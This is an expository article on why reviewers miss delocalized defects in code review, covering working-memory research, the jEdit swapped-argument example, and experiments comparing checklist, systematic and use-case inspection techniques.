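# Working memory, delocalized defects and reading order in code review

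## What must a reviewer hold in mind while reading a code change?

In code review, developers read and check source code that somebody else wrote. Teams use it to find defects, keep the code easy to maintain and spread knowledge of it among colleagues. Companies have largely replaced the formal inspection that Michael Fagan described in 1976 with a lighter form, in which the reviewer reads what a colleague has just edited.

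A reviewer can spot some defects in a code change by reading a single line, but can find others only by relating separate pieces of code, such as a method in one file and a call to it in another. Researchers call the second kind delocalized defects and suspect that finding them depends on working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it.

### What the reviewer sees

On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, a developer opens a pull request to ask a project to accept finished edits. All the edits submitted together for review make up the code change. The reviewer gets a short description and then the edited files, listed by path (folder and file name). Each file appears as a diff, which shows the differences between two versions. The common two-pane view has the old code on the left and the new code on the right, with a few unchanged lines around each edit. The reviewer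 clicks beside a line to comment, and the author replies or corrects the code.

A change part is one piece of a code change, such as an edited method or a block of edited lines. The boundaries between parts are partly a matter of choice. Diff tools split a file's edits into runs of neighbouring lines, but in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) joined all the runs within one method into a single part.

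### A fault in two places

A small change to jEdit, a text editor for programmers, shows what a reviewer has to remember. Baum and colleagues planted defects in the change for an experiment on reviewers' memory. The change lets users rearrange the columns of jEdit's file browser, and it has three parts in two files. One part switches a setting from false to true so that the table header permits reordering. Another adds a method, `columnMoved(int from, int to)`, to `VFSDirectoryEntryTableModel.java`. The method moves a list entry from position `from` to position `to`. The remaining part, in `VFSDirectoryEntryTable.java`, calls this method when a column moves, passing `e.getToIndex()` first and `e.getFromIndex()` second.

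The call's arguments are in the wrong order, but a reviewer can't tell this from the call alone, because a method could take the destination first. Both values are whole numbers, so the compiler accepts them in either order. Suppose the list holds A B C D E and the second entry should go to fourth place, which gives A C D B E. With the arguments swapped, the method moves the fourth entry to second place and produces A D B C E. If the two entries are neighbours, both orders give the same result, so a quick trial might not expose the fault either.

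To notice the defect, the reviewer has to remember from the definition that the method takes the origin first and the destination second, and then check the call against that order. Nothing in the definition marks the order as the detail that will matter. The method's name, its several early exits and its subtraction of one from each position might also matter later. A reviewer who remembers only that some method moves columns will recognise the name in the call and read on. Listing the files by path makes the defect harder to notice, because `VFSDirectoryEntryTable.java` comes before `VFSDirectoryEntryTableModel.java`. The reviewer then reads the call first and has to remember the order of its arguments until reaching the definition in the next file.

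The reviewer can scroll back or search, but people look something up when they have a reason to. Here the reason would be a half-remembered detail that does not fit the code they are now reading.

The new method has two other defects that a reviewer can find without such memory. Before moving anything, the method checks `from` and `to`, and stops if either is below 1 or is equal to or greater than the number of columns. The lower limit is correct if columns are numbered from one, but the upper limit is correct if they are numbered from zero. Baum and colleagues classify both checks as off-by-one errors and local defects. Both halves of each check are on the same line, so a careful reader can catch the mismatch immediately.

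Researchers score a review by its effectiveness, which is the share of existing defects it finds, and its efficiency, which is the number of defects it finds per hour. A reviewer who reports two of these three defects, the faulty checks, after ten minutes but misses the swapped arguments has an effectiveness of two thirds and an efficiency of twelve defects per hour. A reviewer who finds all three in twenty minutes has full effectiveness but an efficiency of only nine defects per hour. Measuring effectiveness requires knowing the total number of defects. Experimenters know the total because they plant the defects themselves, but the records of real projects contain only the defects that somebody found.

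### What the limit counts

Ordinary reading also uses working memory. A reader who reaches the word "it" must still remember the earlier nouns to decide which one is meant. In much the same way, a reviewer who reaches a function call must remember the function's definition.

The best-known estimate of how much people can hold in mind comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller discussed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it, managing about seven decimal digits. He considered whether the limit was a fixed amount of information, measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about ten bits, so with a limit of 23 bits people should recall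 two or three such words. In an experiment by J. R. M. Hayes, people recalled about five. They recalled about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, although a 23-bit limit predicts 23.

So the limit depended on the number of items and hardly at all on how much each item contained. Miller called such an item a chunk. The five words were also about fifteen speech sounds, but the listeners had already learned to hear them as words. A beginner in telegraphy hears each dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, then words and whole phrases, remembering more of the message at each step.

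Training can extend this considerably. Sidney Smith, whose work Miller reports, practiced translating groups of binary digits into single numbers until he could repeat about forty binary digits after one presentation. His twenty volunteers had studied the translation for only five or ten minutes, and they improved less than the scheme should have allowed. Apparently the translation must be almost automatic, or a person misses part of the next group while still working on the last one. Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in several kinds of experiment by coincidence.

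Programmers form chunks as well. An experienced one may store `columnMoved(int from, int to)` as a single idea that includes the order of the arguments. A novice has to keep the name, the two parameters and their order as separate items. The experienced reader might distrust a call that passes "to, from" before seeing the definition, because it reverses the usual order, and would then be relying on knowledge instead of memory. Bergersen and Gustafsson (2011), whose study Baum and colleagues cite, found that working memory influences programming performance through programming knowledge, which grows with experience.

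Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, argued that seven is too high because people who repeat back digits also rehearse them silently and group them as they go. When experimenters prevent this, the limit drops to between three and five chunks, averaging about four (Cowan 2001, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*). Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with whatever else the person has in mind. Someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in "fbicbsibmirs" can remember four chunks instead of twelve separate letters.

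Psychologists still disagree about the figure, partly because they do not count the same things. One common test shows a number of coloured squares for a fraction of a second and then asks whether a particular square has changed colour. If a person remembers *k* of the *N* squares and guesses about the rest, then

*k* = *N* × (*H* + *R* − 1),

where *H* is the share of real changes that the person detects and *R* is the share of unchanged squares that the person correctly calls unchanged. Somebody who faces eight squares and scores 75 per cent on both counts holds 8 × 0.5 = 4 of them. Young adults often come out between three and four. In a different test, where people press a learned key for every feature they spot in a figure, estimates run to about six. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, gave people both tests and found that the results correlated,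 with the key-pressing test about one unit higher than the briefly shown squares. They concluded that both tests draw on the same capacity, but that in the squares test one unit goes to the mental operation itself, which the usual count leaves out. A reviewer may be in a similar situation. The question "do these arguments match the parameters?" could take up room beside the facts it is meant to compare.

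Cowan's figure holds under strict conditions, so it does not show that a reviewer can keep track of four methods. He excludes tasks in which the material stays in view and tasks in which people must store intermediate results along with the items, and code review is both. It is safer to conclude only that the number is small. Having the code on the screen may not remove the limit. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) see reasons to think that the limit also restricts how much of the visible surroundings a person can keep available for thought at once.

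Oberauer and colleagues compare three explanations of why working memory is limited. Memories might fade within seconds unless rehearsed, share a fixed supply of some mental resource, or interfere with one another. They judge that interference explains the findings best, though it has difficulties too, and that fading is untenable as an explanation, at least for verbal material. If this carries over to code, what the reviewer reads between the definition and the call matters more than the time that passes, and half a dozen other methods with parameters called `from`, `to` and `index` would make the definition harder to remember than a pause would.

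Cowan, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *The Relation Between Attention and Memory*, hold that memories do decay quickly when a person paid too little attention to the item in the first place, as might happen with a method that the reviewer skimmed. They also describe a way around the limit. Ideas held in the focus of attention together can combine into a new chunk, which then moves out of the focus but remains within easy reach. A reviewer who has properly understood `columnMoved` need not keep repeating its parameters through the rest of the file, but must recall their order when the call appears, so that both are in mind at once.

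### Measuring one person's capacity

People differ in how much they can hold in mind. Psychologists estimate this capacity with complex span tests, which alternate remembering with another mental task. In the reading span test, a person reads a series of unrelated sentences and then recalls the last word of each. Most people recall only three or four words, as Allen, Baddeley and Hitch (2026) note in *Awareness as the heart of working memory*.

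The operation span test replaces the sentences with arithmetic. The screen shows a simple calculation, such as (2 × 3 + 12) / 2, and then, once the person has solved it, a letter to remember. After several rounds, the person recalls the letters and starts a new series. The score is the number of letters recalled correctly. The calculations interfere with silent rehearsal of the letters, so the test is fairly similar to reviewing, where the reader must also remember one thing while working out another.

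The score adds up letters over many series, so it ranks people against each other but does not measure how many chunks a person can hold. Unsworth, Heitz and Schrock (2005) automated the test in *An automated version of the operation span task*, and others later shortened it. Researchers at the Engle Lab, who distribute the short forms of several span tests, explain in *Shortened Versions* that they designed them to be used together. A short operation span test used alone gives a rougher estimate than the longer version.

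### Load, effort and the size of a change

Psychologists use "capacity" to describe a person's working memory and "load" to describe what a task demands. Cognitive load is the load a task puts on a particular person's mind. Mental load is the part of cognitive load that comes only from the task and its surroundings, regardless of who does the work. Mental effort is what the person puts into the task.

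Baum and colleagues explain the difference with mental arithmetic. Adding numbers with more digits imposes a higher mental load. A given sum has the same mental load for a young child and an older student, but with equal effort the student can solve sums that are too hard for the child. In review, a swapped argument in a call two files away from the function's definition imposes the same mental load on everyone who reads the change in the same order. A newcomer to the project will probably find it more taxing than the maintainer does, and a tired maintainer may not make the effort. A tool that shows the definition beside the call lowers the mental load but doesn't change the reviewer's capacity.

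Mental load is hard to judge from the size of a change, because working memory holds chunks, and a chunk doesn't correspond to a set number of lines or files. Forty lines that move a familiar block of code may amount to one chunk for a reader who recognises the move, while a single dense condition may take up several. The usual measures can also rank changes differently, as they did for the two larger changes in the jEdit experiment, each of which touched seven files. One had 490 visible lines, many of them moved, and a cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through the code) of 57. The other had 233 visible lines but a complexity of 83.

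## What makes a plan or a defect delocalized?

The idea of delocalized code comes from research on software maintenance, the work of correcting and extending existing programs. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, describe programs in terms of goals and plans. A goal is the intention behind a piece of code, and a plan is a technique for achieving it. To add up a series of numbers, for example, a programmer sets a total to zero, then repeatedly reads a number and adds it to the total. Experienced programmers know this plan so well that they can recognise it from the line `Total = Total + New` and then see how the neighbouring lines fit into it.

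A plan is usually smaller than an algorithm. Mergesort, for example, combines plans for splitting a sequence in two, sorting pairs, merging sorted lists and repeating the process on ever smaller pieces. Programmers can nest, interleave or merge plans, so the lines of a single plan need not be next to each other. Letovsky and Soloway call a plan delocalized when its lines are scattered over different parts of the program. Their central claim is that readers are less likely to recognise such a plan correctly.

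### A counter with a distant purpose

Letovsky and Soloway videotaped six professional programmers who thought aloud while modifying a program. Four were experts with three to twenty years of experience, and two were juniors. The program, about 300 lines of Fortran in 15 routines, managed a small database of names, addresses and phone numbers. It came with an overview, a description of every routine and its variables, a chart of which routine called which, and a sample session. The programmers had 90 minutes to add a feature that let users restore a record deleted earlier in the same session, and three of the six finished.

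One programmer wrote the new `RESTORE` routine by copying the existing `DELETE` routine and adapting it. In `DELETE` he came across a line he did not understand:

`NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1`

He looked up the variable and read that it held the number of changes made to the database during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line without altering it.

The counter's purpose was to tell the program, at the end of a session, whether it needed to write the database back to its file. The main routine contained the line that would have told him so:

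`IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB(...)`

The program calls the routine that writes the file if the number of changes is not zero. Suppose a user deletes one record and then restores it. `DELETE` raises the counter from 0 to 1, and the copied line in `RESTORE` raises it to 2. The program then wastes time rewriting a file whose contents have not changed, though it loses no data. `RESTORE` should have subtracted one, which would have brought the counter back to 0.

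Some of the programmers remarked that the documentation was better than average, but it gave only the variable's role (what it holds) and left out its goal (what the program uses it for). The programmer was not looking at the main routine when he made his guess, so he had not forgotten the test in it.

Another line in `DELETE` set a variable called `IREC` to zero, which visibly puzzled four of the six programmers. `IREC` normally pointed to the current record. When two consecutive commands named the same person, the search routine saved time by reusing the pointer, and the zero stopped it from reusing a pointer to a deleted record. One programmer learned this by following the variable forward through the code. A more experienced colleague immediately decided that the zero meant "no such record", its usual meaning according to the documentation. His version of the program then searched the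 database unnecessarily whenever a user restored a record straight after deleting it.

Unnecessary code can also be hard to notice when a plan is scattered. The routine for creating records did not add any once the database was full, and the routine for loading the file checked again that the file did not hold too many. Neither the program's original author nor any of the readers noticed that the second check was redundant, because each check looked sensible on its own.

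Letovsky and Soloway suggest that programmers settle for a guess when it seems plausible, when checking it looks like a lot of work and when the matter seems unimportant. That fits the recordings well. But the study had six participants and no version of the program with the scattered lines together, so it can show how such misreadings happen but not how many more of them scattering causes. The study is also old, like much of the research on how programmers understand code. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers’ Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, calls for studies of programmers who work with modern practices and tools.

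### Pointing readers to the distant parts

Letovsky and Soloway's first remedy was to document goals as well as roles. The entry for `NCHNGE` would also record that the program uses the counter to decide whether to update the file, so a reader could look up the reason for any line of the plan. For a variable like `IREC`, they recommended a comment beside each line that changes it in a way its role does not explain. For redundant code, they proposed a more ambitious form of documentation, with an entry for every plan in the program that lists its steps and points to the lines that carry them out. An entry for preventing overflow would list both routines that guard against it, and a reader who compared them would have a fair chance of seeing that one is enough.

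In *Designing Documentation to Compensate for Delocalized Plans*, Soloway, Pinto and colleagues (1988) defined a delocalized plan as one whose code is "distributed non-contiguously in a program", a definition that later researchers quote. Soloway and colleagues argued that readers see only fragments of such a plan at a time and draw error-prone conclusions from the code in front of them.

They also described two ways of getting to know a program. A systematic reader traces how the whole program runs from the beginning, sometimes by working through it with actual values. An as-needed reader studies only the parts that seem useful for the task. The contrast goes back to *Mental models and software maintenance* (Littman, Pinto, Letovsky and colleagues, 1987). The study used videotapes of experienced programmers extending a personnel database. The systematic readers learned how the parts of the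 program affected one another and made changes that worked, while the as-needed readers missed those interactions and failed.

The programmers chose their own strategies, so the result does not prove that systematic reading caused their success. Better programmers may have been more inclined to read everything. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), by contrast, watched experts modify a complex Pascal program by reading as needed. The experts looked closely only at code they considered directly relevant and otherwise relied on hypotheses about what the program did. A programmer can read 300 lines from start to finish, but nobody reads a large system that way before every change. An as-needed reader can therefore wrongly judge a distant line to be irrelevant, or never learn that it exists.

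### From plans to defects

Misreading a scattered plan may lead a maintainer to introduce a defect or an inspector to overlook an existing one. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) applied the idea of delocalization to inspection. They call a defect delocalized when the information needed to recognise it is distributed throughout the software. They were interested in object-oriented programs, which are built from units called classes that combine data with the methods that work on it.

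*Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes the experiment in full. The inspectors were 47 third-year computer science students at the University of Strathclyde, six of whom dropped out. They had already designed and programmed a library system as coursework. For the experiment, they received about 200 lines of unfamiliar Java code that added videos and reservations to the system, along with a specification and a class diagram. They had up to two hours to find the defects on paper, using any method they liked. Eighteen students inspected one version of the code and 23 inspected another. Each version contained ten defects, some left over from the lecturer's programming and others planted. The students found between six and seven on average.

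Dunsmore ranked the twenty defects by the share of students who found them. He labeled each one with keywords that recorded, for example, whether it involved a library class, an inherited method or missing code, and whether a reader needed to see one method, one class or several classes to identify it. A data-mining program searched the keywords for patterns that distinguished the hard defects. Dunsmore also marked nine defects as non-local, meaning that fully understanding them required information from outside the 200 lines.

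Six of these nine defects were each found by half the students or fewer, compared with two of the other eleven. The average discovery rate was 51 per cent for the non-local defects and 76 per cent for the rest. Much of that gap comes from a single fault, a loop that deleted elements from a list while stepping through it. It was in both versions of the code, so it counts twice among the nine, and no student found it in either. Without it, the average for non-local defects rises to 65 per cent. Dunsmore's experiment was exploratory and tested no hypothesis, and twenty defects are too few to separate the effect of scattering from other things that made a fault hard to see.

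Of the three non-local defects that most students did find, two contradicted both the class diagram and what the students knew about libraries, and readers could guess the third by making reasonable assumptions about the method it was in. Readers can therefore sometimes suspect a defect without the distant information they need to understand it fully.

Dunsmore followed up with an email survey of software professionals. He received only 13 replies, some of them through former students of the university, so the survey is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. But when asked which characteristics made defects troublesome, 12 of the 13 respondents chose information spread across several classes, and none chose information contained in a single method.

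### Why object-oriented code scatters information

One of the harder defects was in a method called `purge`, which was supposed to remove reservations whose date had passed. It compared today's date with each reservation in a list:

`if (today.after((Reservation)reservations.elementAt(i)))`

The method should compare today's date with the reservation's date, but it passes the whole reservation to `after` because the call to `getDate()` is missing. The code still compiles because `after` accepts any object. When the object is not a date, the comparison returns false, so old reservations stay in the list forever. Half the students whose code had this defect found it.

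To confirm the mistake, a reader has to know what `elementAt` returns, what `after` expects, what the date class inherits from its parent class, and that a reservation has a method that returns its date. None of this is in `purge`, and some of it is in Java's library, which the students had not written and were not inspecting.

Dunsmore blames several features of object-oriented languages for this kind of scattering. Inheritance lets a class use methods from a more general class, so the code behind a call may be one or more levels further up. Dynamic binding adds uncertainty about which code will run. If books and videos each have their own version of a method, a call on a library item runs the version that matches the item's type when the program runs, so a reader may need to check both. Good object-oriented style also favours small methods that pass much of their work on to other methods.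 Each is easy to read, but understanding what one does can mean following a chain of calls through several classes.

Programmers can reduce these connections without reducing what a reader has to understand. Under the Law of Demeter, a well-known style rule, a method communicates only with its immediate neighbours. A method that used to fetch an object from a neighbour and then call it now calls the neighbour, which calls the object. The method depends on fewer classes, but an inspector must still read the neighbour's code to understand what happens. Dunsmore estimates that following every such trail could make a 200-line inspection about ten times as large. Procedural programs have the same problem to a lesser degree, as the Fortran database showed. Dunsmore and his colleagues responded by developing techniques to spare the inspector some of this reading.

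### Deciding what counts

A delocalized defect is one that a reviewer can find only, or far more easily, by combining knowledge of several places in the code. The definition includes "far more easily" because readers can guess some defects. In experiments, the researcher who planted the defects or analysed the results usually judges what counts as far more easily. That judgement depends on the reader the researcher has in mind, since a reviewer who knows Java's date class by heart needs to look at fewer places to find the fault in `purge` than a student does.

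Dunsmore's labels show how hard it can be to decide whether a defect is delocalized. He coded two defects as requiring information from several classes but did not mark them as non-local, presumably because all those classes were within the 200 lines. He coded another as identifiable from one method, yet marked it as non-local. His main result does not depend on these cases. If every defect that requires more than one method counts as delocalized, the average discovery rates are 54 per cent for delocalized defects and 78 per cent for the rest, almost the same gap as with his labels.

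A yes-or-no label also leaves out distance. A call that contradicts a method ten lines above it gets the same label as one that contradicts a method six files away. If interference causes forgetting, as Oberauer and colleagues argue, the amount and similarity of the code in between should matter a great deal. The number of places involved should matter too, since `purge` requires a reader to combine facts about four classes, while a swapped pair of arguments requires comparing only a call and a definition. An experiment that records only the yes-or-no label groups easy combinations with very demanding ones.

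Where the evidence lies matters even more for working memory. Sometimes all of it is within the code change, as with the swapped arguments in the jEdit example, and a reviewer who reads the whole change will see both pieces and must connect them. The students faced a similar problem with a misplaced call to `purge`. They could recognise the mistake only if they knew what the method did, and its definition came later in the code they were inspecting. Only a third of the students given this defect found it, most of them long after passing the call. Because the definition was among the 200 lines, Dunsmore did not count the defect as non-local.

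In other cases the decisive piece is in code that the change does not touch. If the programmer who copied the counter had submitted his work as a pull request, the reviewer would have seen the new `RESTORE` routine with `NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1` in it. The test that shows why the line is wrong was in the main routine, and the diff would not have included it unless the new feature required an edit nearby. Even an excellent memory would not have helped a reviewer who did not know the main routine. Such a reviewer needs a reason to look for the test, or a tool that displays it. All nine of Dunsmore's non-local defects depended at least partly on information outside the inspected code, so his students may have had difficulty as much because of what they did not look up as because of what they could not keep in mind.

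## Can a prescribed way of reading help inspectors find delocalized defects?

The students in Dunsmore's first experiment read ad hoc, without a reading technique (a prescribed procedure for finding defects by reading code). Most of them seem to have read the pages in order. *The development and evaluation of three diverse techniques for object-oriented code inspection* (2003) describes three techniques that Dunsmore, Roper and Wood designed to improve on this.

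A reading technique for delocalized defects has to deal with three problems, which Dunsmore calls chunking, reading strategy and "localising the delocalisation". Chunking here means dividing a system into portions small enough to inspect, and is unrelated to chunks in memory. It is difficult because classes depend on one another, so almost any division separates some code from the code needed to understand it. The reading strategy is the order in which an inspector reads a portion. Localising the delocalisation means giving the inspector the necessary information from outside the portion without making them read the whole system.

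Dunsmore thought existing techniques did little to help inspectors find the facts they were missing. A typical checklist of the time had questions about matching brackets, strings and open files, and inspectors could answer most of them without looking outside the method they were inspecting.

### Writing down what each method does

The first technique, which Dunsmore calls systematic or abstraction-driven reading, starts with an analysis of which classes depend on which others. Inspectors first read the class with the fewest dependencies, starting with the method that has the fewest. Dunsmore ranked the kinds of dependency from his own experience. Methods that call only methods the inspector has already read come early, those that call unread code in their own class come later, and those that call code outside the inspection come last.

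For each method, the inspector writes an abstract specification, a short statement in ordinary English of what the method returns or changes, given its inputs and the object's prior state. It leaves out loops, conditions and temporary variables. When a line depends on another class, the inspector has to read that class, its documentation or an earlier specification of it until they understand enough to write the statement.

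Dunsmore's example is `isRegistered`, a method that checks whether an email address belongs to a registered library user. It sets a variable called `found` to false, goes through the list of users and compares each user's address with the one it received. If the two match, it runs this line:

`found = false;`

At the end it returns `found`. To describe the method, the inspector has to find out what `elementAt` and `getEmail` return and what `equals` compares. They then write that the method returns false if the address matches a registered user's, and returns false otherwise. It would be hard to write that sentence without noticing that the line should set `found` to true.

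After somebody has corrected the method, an inspector who reaches a call to it can read a one-sentence specification instead of remembering the loop or rereading it. As inspectors work through a system, more classes acquire specifications, so there should be less to trace.

This plan has two weak points. When classes depend on each other in a circle, no reading order puts every definition before its use. Also, a specification replaces memory only if inspectors look at it, and those who feel sure they remember the method may not look.

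### Questions and scenarios

For the second technique, Dunsmore wrote a checklist of 18 questions derived from 46 defects in his earlier experiments. The inspector first answers questions about the class as a whole, such as whether it inherits what the design requires. They then answer a dozen questions about each method, finishing one method before starting the next. Dunsmore took this rule from the software engineer Watts Humphrey, who argued that inspectors who jump between methods lose the mental context they have built up. Questions about inherited methods that the class replaces with its own come last, when the inspector knows the class better.

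An inspector can answer some of these questions from the method alone, such as whether it uses all its parameters, but others require looking at code elsewhere. Question 9 is whether the call passes the correct values in the correct order. To answer it for the jEdit change, an inspector would have to go from the call to the definition of `columnMoved`. They would also know from the question which detail of the definition matters, so they would not have to rely on having happened to memorise it.

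The third technique follows the program as it runs. A use case describes something a user does with the system, such as cancelling a flight booking. The inspector thinks up several scenarios for it, notes what should happen in each, and traces them on a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which objects call each other's methods. When the trace reaches a class under inspection, the inspector checks that its code does what the scenario requires.

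In Dunsmore's airline example, customers can cancel for a half refund until the day before departure. A method called `isEarlierThanTomorrow` should therefore return true for a flight that leaves today or has already left. The code compares the flight's year, month and day with today's and returns true only if all three match. An inspector who follows the scenario of a flight that left yesterday expects true, works through the comparison and gets false. The comparison looks reasonable when read alone, but the inspector sees the fault because the scenario supplies a date that the code does not handle.

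In use-case reading, inspectors do not read code that the chosen use case does not run. The method also depends on diagrams from the design stage. Diagrams drawn from the finished code instead will reproduce its defects.

### Systematic reading against ad hoc reading

Dunsmore first compared the systematic technique with ad hoc reading. He recruited a new group of 64 third-year students at Strathclyde and analysed the results of 53. The students had just programmed a hotel booking system as coursework, and they inspected two extensions to it, each about 200 lines of Java. One extension handled gym bookings in a single class, and the other handled conference rooms in three classes. Every student read one extension ad hoc and, two weeks later, the other systematically, with up to 90 minutes for each.

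The systematic readers found slightly more defects. On average, they found 3.9 of the 13 defects in the gym code, compared with 3.4 for the ad hoc readers, and 3.4 of the 10 in the conference code, compared with 3.0. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.51 and p = 0.37), so differences this large would often arise by chance. Everybody also used the systematic technique second, so practice could explain even the small gain.

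The individual defects are more informative than the averages. Three of the delocalized defects were missed by every ad hoc reader but found by 32, 18 and 12 per cent of the systematic readers (eight, five and three students respectively).

The ad hoc readers were more likely to notice another defect, which 75 per cent of them found, compared with 32 per cent of the systematic readers. A method in the conference code passed its parameters to another method in the wrong order, much like the call in the jEdit change. Dunsmore does not count this defect as delocalized, but it is a mismatch between a call and a definition in another class. The systematic readers had already inspected the called method and written a specification for it, so they had both the favourable order and a written reminder. Dunsmore suspects that the technique discouraged them from looking back.

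The students' reading habits fit this explanation. Each time students began reading a method, they wrote down the time in boxes printed above it. All the ad hoc readers went through the code more than once, nearly half of them two or three times. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the systematic readers read it exactly once, and most of the rest reread only a few methods. Someone who makes several quick passes sees the call again after reading the definition, and may then notice a defect they could not have recognized earlier.

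The technique may also suit some people better than others. Of the nine students who had found the fewest defects ad hoc, eight improved when they read systematically. Of the twelve who had found the most, eight did about as well as before and four did clearly worse. Some of this would be expected with any technique, because people with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next. But in the next experiment, Dunsmore avoided that problem by ranking students by their earlier programming marks, and found a similar pattern. Stronger students tended to find more defects than weaker ones with the checklist and the use cases, but fewer than weaker ones with the systematic technique.

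### All three techniques together

That experiment had 69 new students, 23 for each technique, and no ad hoc group. The students had up to 90 minutes to inspect two Java classes, about 200 lines in all, that added reservations to an airline booking system. The code contained 14 defects, eight of them delocalized. Dunsmore lists how many students found each defect, which allows separate averages for the delocalized defects and the rest.

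| | Checklist | Systematic | Use case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found per student, of 14 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Average discovery rate, delocalized defects | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Average discovery rate, other defects | 62% | 42% | 46% |
| False alarms per student | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes used | 72 | 77 | 82 |

The checklist readers found the most defects and took the least time. Dunsmore calls the overall difference between the three groups significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the usual 5 per cent (p = 0.088). He calculated that an experiment of this size had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

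In *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2003) conclude that the checklist was the most effective technique overall but that the systematic, abstraction-driven technique seems to deal better with delocalization. The discovery rates give the second claim little support. Systematic readers found 84 delocalized defects and checklist readers found 82, counting each defect once for every student who found it. The systematic readers' results for delocalized defects stand out only because they found so few of the other defects.

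The checklist's lead may be partly an artefact too. Dunsmore had derived its questions from defects in the earlier experiments, and 11 of the 14 defects in this one resembled those. One local defect was a parameter that a method never used. The checklist included a question about unused parameters, and 83 per cent of the students using it found the defect, compared with 26 per cent of the systematic readers and 22 per cent of the use-case readers. This defect alone accounts for almost half of the checklist's lead over the systematic technique on local defects. Dunsmore acknowledges the problem but also sees the result as support for basing checklists on a team's own past defects.

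The use-case technique came last overall but clearly succeeded on one defect, a missing method call. Thirty per cent of the use-case readers noticed it, compared with 26 per cent of the checklist readers and none of the systematic readers. A specification describes the code that is there, so an inspector can spot missing code only by comparing the code with another document. The use-case readers had a sequence diagram that showed the missing call. Dunsmore recommends that teams combine at least two techniques. These differences fit that recommendation, but his experiments compared individual readers and did not formally test such teams.

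### Tests on C++ frameworks

Abdelnabi, Cantone and colleagues (2004), in *Comparing code reading techniques applied to object-oriented software frameworks*, tested the checklist and the systematic technique on a framework, a deliberately incomplete program that other developers turn into applications by filling in the missing parts. They also tested their own technique, functionality-based reading. Before the inspection, somebody lists what the framework is supposed to do, where the code for each function begins and which other functions it uses. Inspectors then use this list to follow each function through the code.

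*Building a Body of Knowledge from Families of Software Empirical Studies* (Abdelnabi, 2006) describes the experiment, in which 28 pairs of computer science students at the University of Kaiserslautern had up to four hours to inspect about 1,000 lines of C++ from a telephone system, with 11 planted defects. The task was hard for them because their course had taught Java. Pairs found an average of 0.5 defects with the checklist, 0.75 with the systematic technique and 1.6 with functionality-based reading. Functionality-based reading was significantly more effective than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

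Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured the defect detection rate, which takes time into account, and found that the systematic technique did significantly better than the checklist. This result rests on very few defects, as Abdelnabi lists only five correct detections with a recorded time for the systematic pairs and four for the checklist pairs. The systematic pairs had also received too short a lecture to learn their technique properly. Abdelnabi and colleagues caution that they had barely adapted the two older techniques to frameworks and that it was too early for strong conclusions.

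Abdelnabi repeated the experiment at the University of Rome "Tor Vergata" with 60 more advanced students, again in pairs, who had three hours to inspect about 1,100 lines. This time the systematic technique beat the checklist. Its pairs found about 3.5 of the 11 defects on average, compared with 1.1 for the checklist pairs and 3.6 for the functionality-based pairs. Both other techniques differed from the checklist by a statistically significant margin.

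However, Abdelnabi changed the systematic technique by giving its users finished abstract specifications instead of having them write their own. No other group received these specifications, so the groups differed in the documents they had as well as in how they read. The systematic pairs also found fewer defects in the long class that came last in their order than in either of the two classes before it. Neither experiment reports delocalized defects separately, so the Rome result supports systematic reading in general but does not show that it helps people connect distant pieces of code.

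### Less to remember or more careful reading?

A technique like this could help in at least two ways. It could lower the reader's cognitive load, because a written sentence replaces a method that the reader would otherwise have to remember. It could also make people read more actively, because describing a method in a sentence takes more than a glance at the code. If the second explanation is right, the reader benefits from writing the sentence, and it hardly matters whether anyone rereads it.

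The students' comments after the hotel experiment mostly support active reading as the explanation. Thirty said that writing specifications encouraged understanding or made them read every line, while only six mentioned that they could reread a specification in place of the method. Most of the systematic readers found more than half of their total defects on the first pass, when they had few specifications to consult. They also did badly on the parameters in the wrong order, where they should have done well if the specifications had reduced the load on memory as intended.

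The technique may even have added to the load while people were using it. In the hotel experiment, 29 students complained that the specifications took a lot of time. In the airline experiment, students complained that following references to other classes overloaded them mentally. They had to keep track of the method, the class they were looking up and the sentence they were writing, all at once. A specification might still save effort for a later inspector who didn't have to write it. Dunsmore considered this one of the main advantages, but said that its value still needed testing.

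The best evidence for lower working memory load comes from Rome, where the systematic pairs did well without writing anything, so active writing can't explain their success. But the finished specifications also told them what the framework was meant to do, which the checklist pairs had to gather from more general documents. The systematic pairs may have done well because of this extra information rather than because they had less to remember.

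Extra information could account for some of Dunsmore's results as well. His systematic readers had to trace references outside the code, whereas ad hoc readers could ignore them. If a student found a defect only because the technique sent them to read another class, the technique had helped with searching rather than remembering. Neither Dunsmore nor Abdelnabi tested participants' working memory or measured their cognitive load. An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving all readers the same facts, having one group write them down and another receive them in writing, and comparing how many delocalized defects each group found.

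### From whole classes to code changes

All the participants in these experiments were students who had just learned their technique, usually from a lecture and one or two practice sessions. Many blamed their inexperience for the defects they missed. Professionals with months of practice might write specifications faster and benefit more from them, but they might also find the prescribed order a hindrance, as the stronger students apparently did.

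The systems were also small. Dunsmore's hotel program had a few thousand lines, and his students had written their own version of it, so a reference to another class seldom led them far into unfamiliar code. He wondered how well the techniques would work in a large system. Written specifications might help readers more there, because there is more to look up, but readers might also spend more time tracing calls before any specifications exist.

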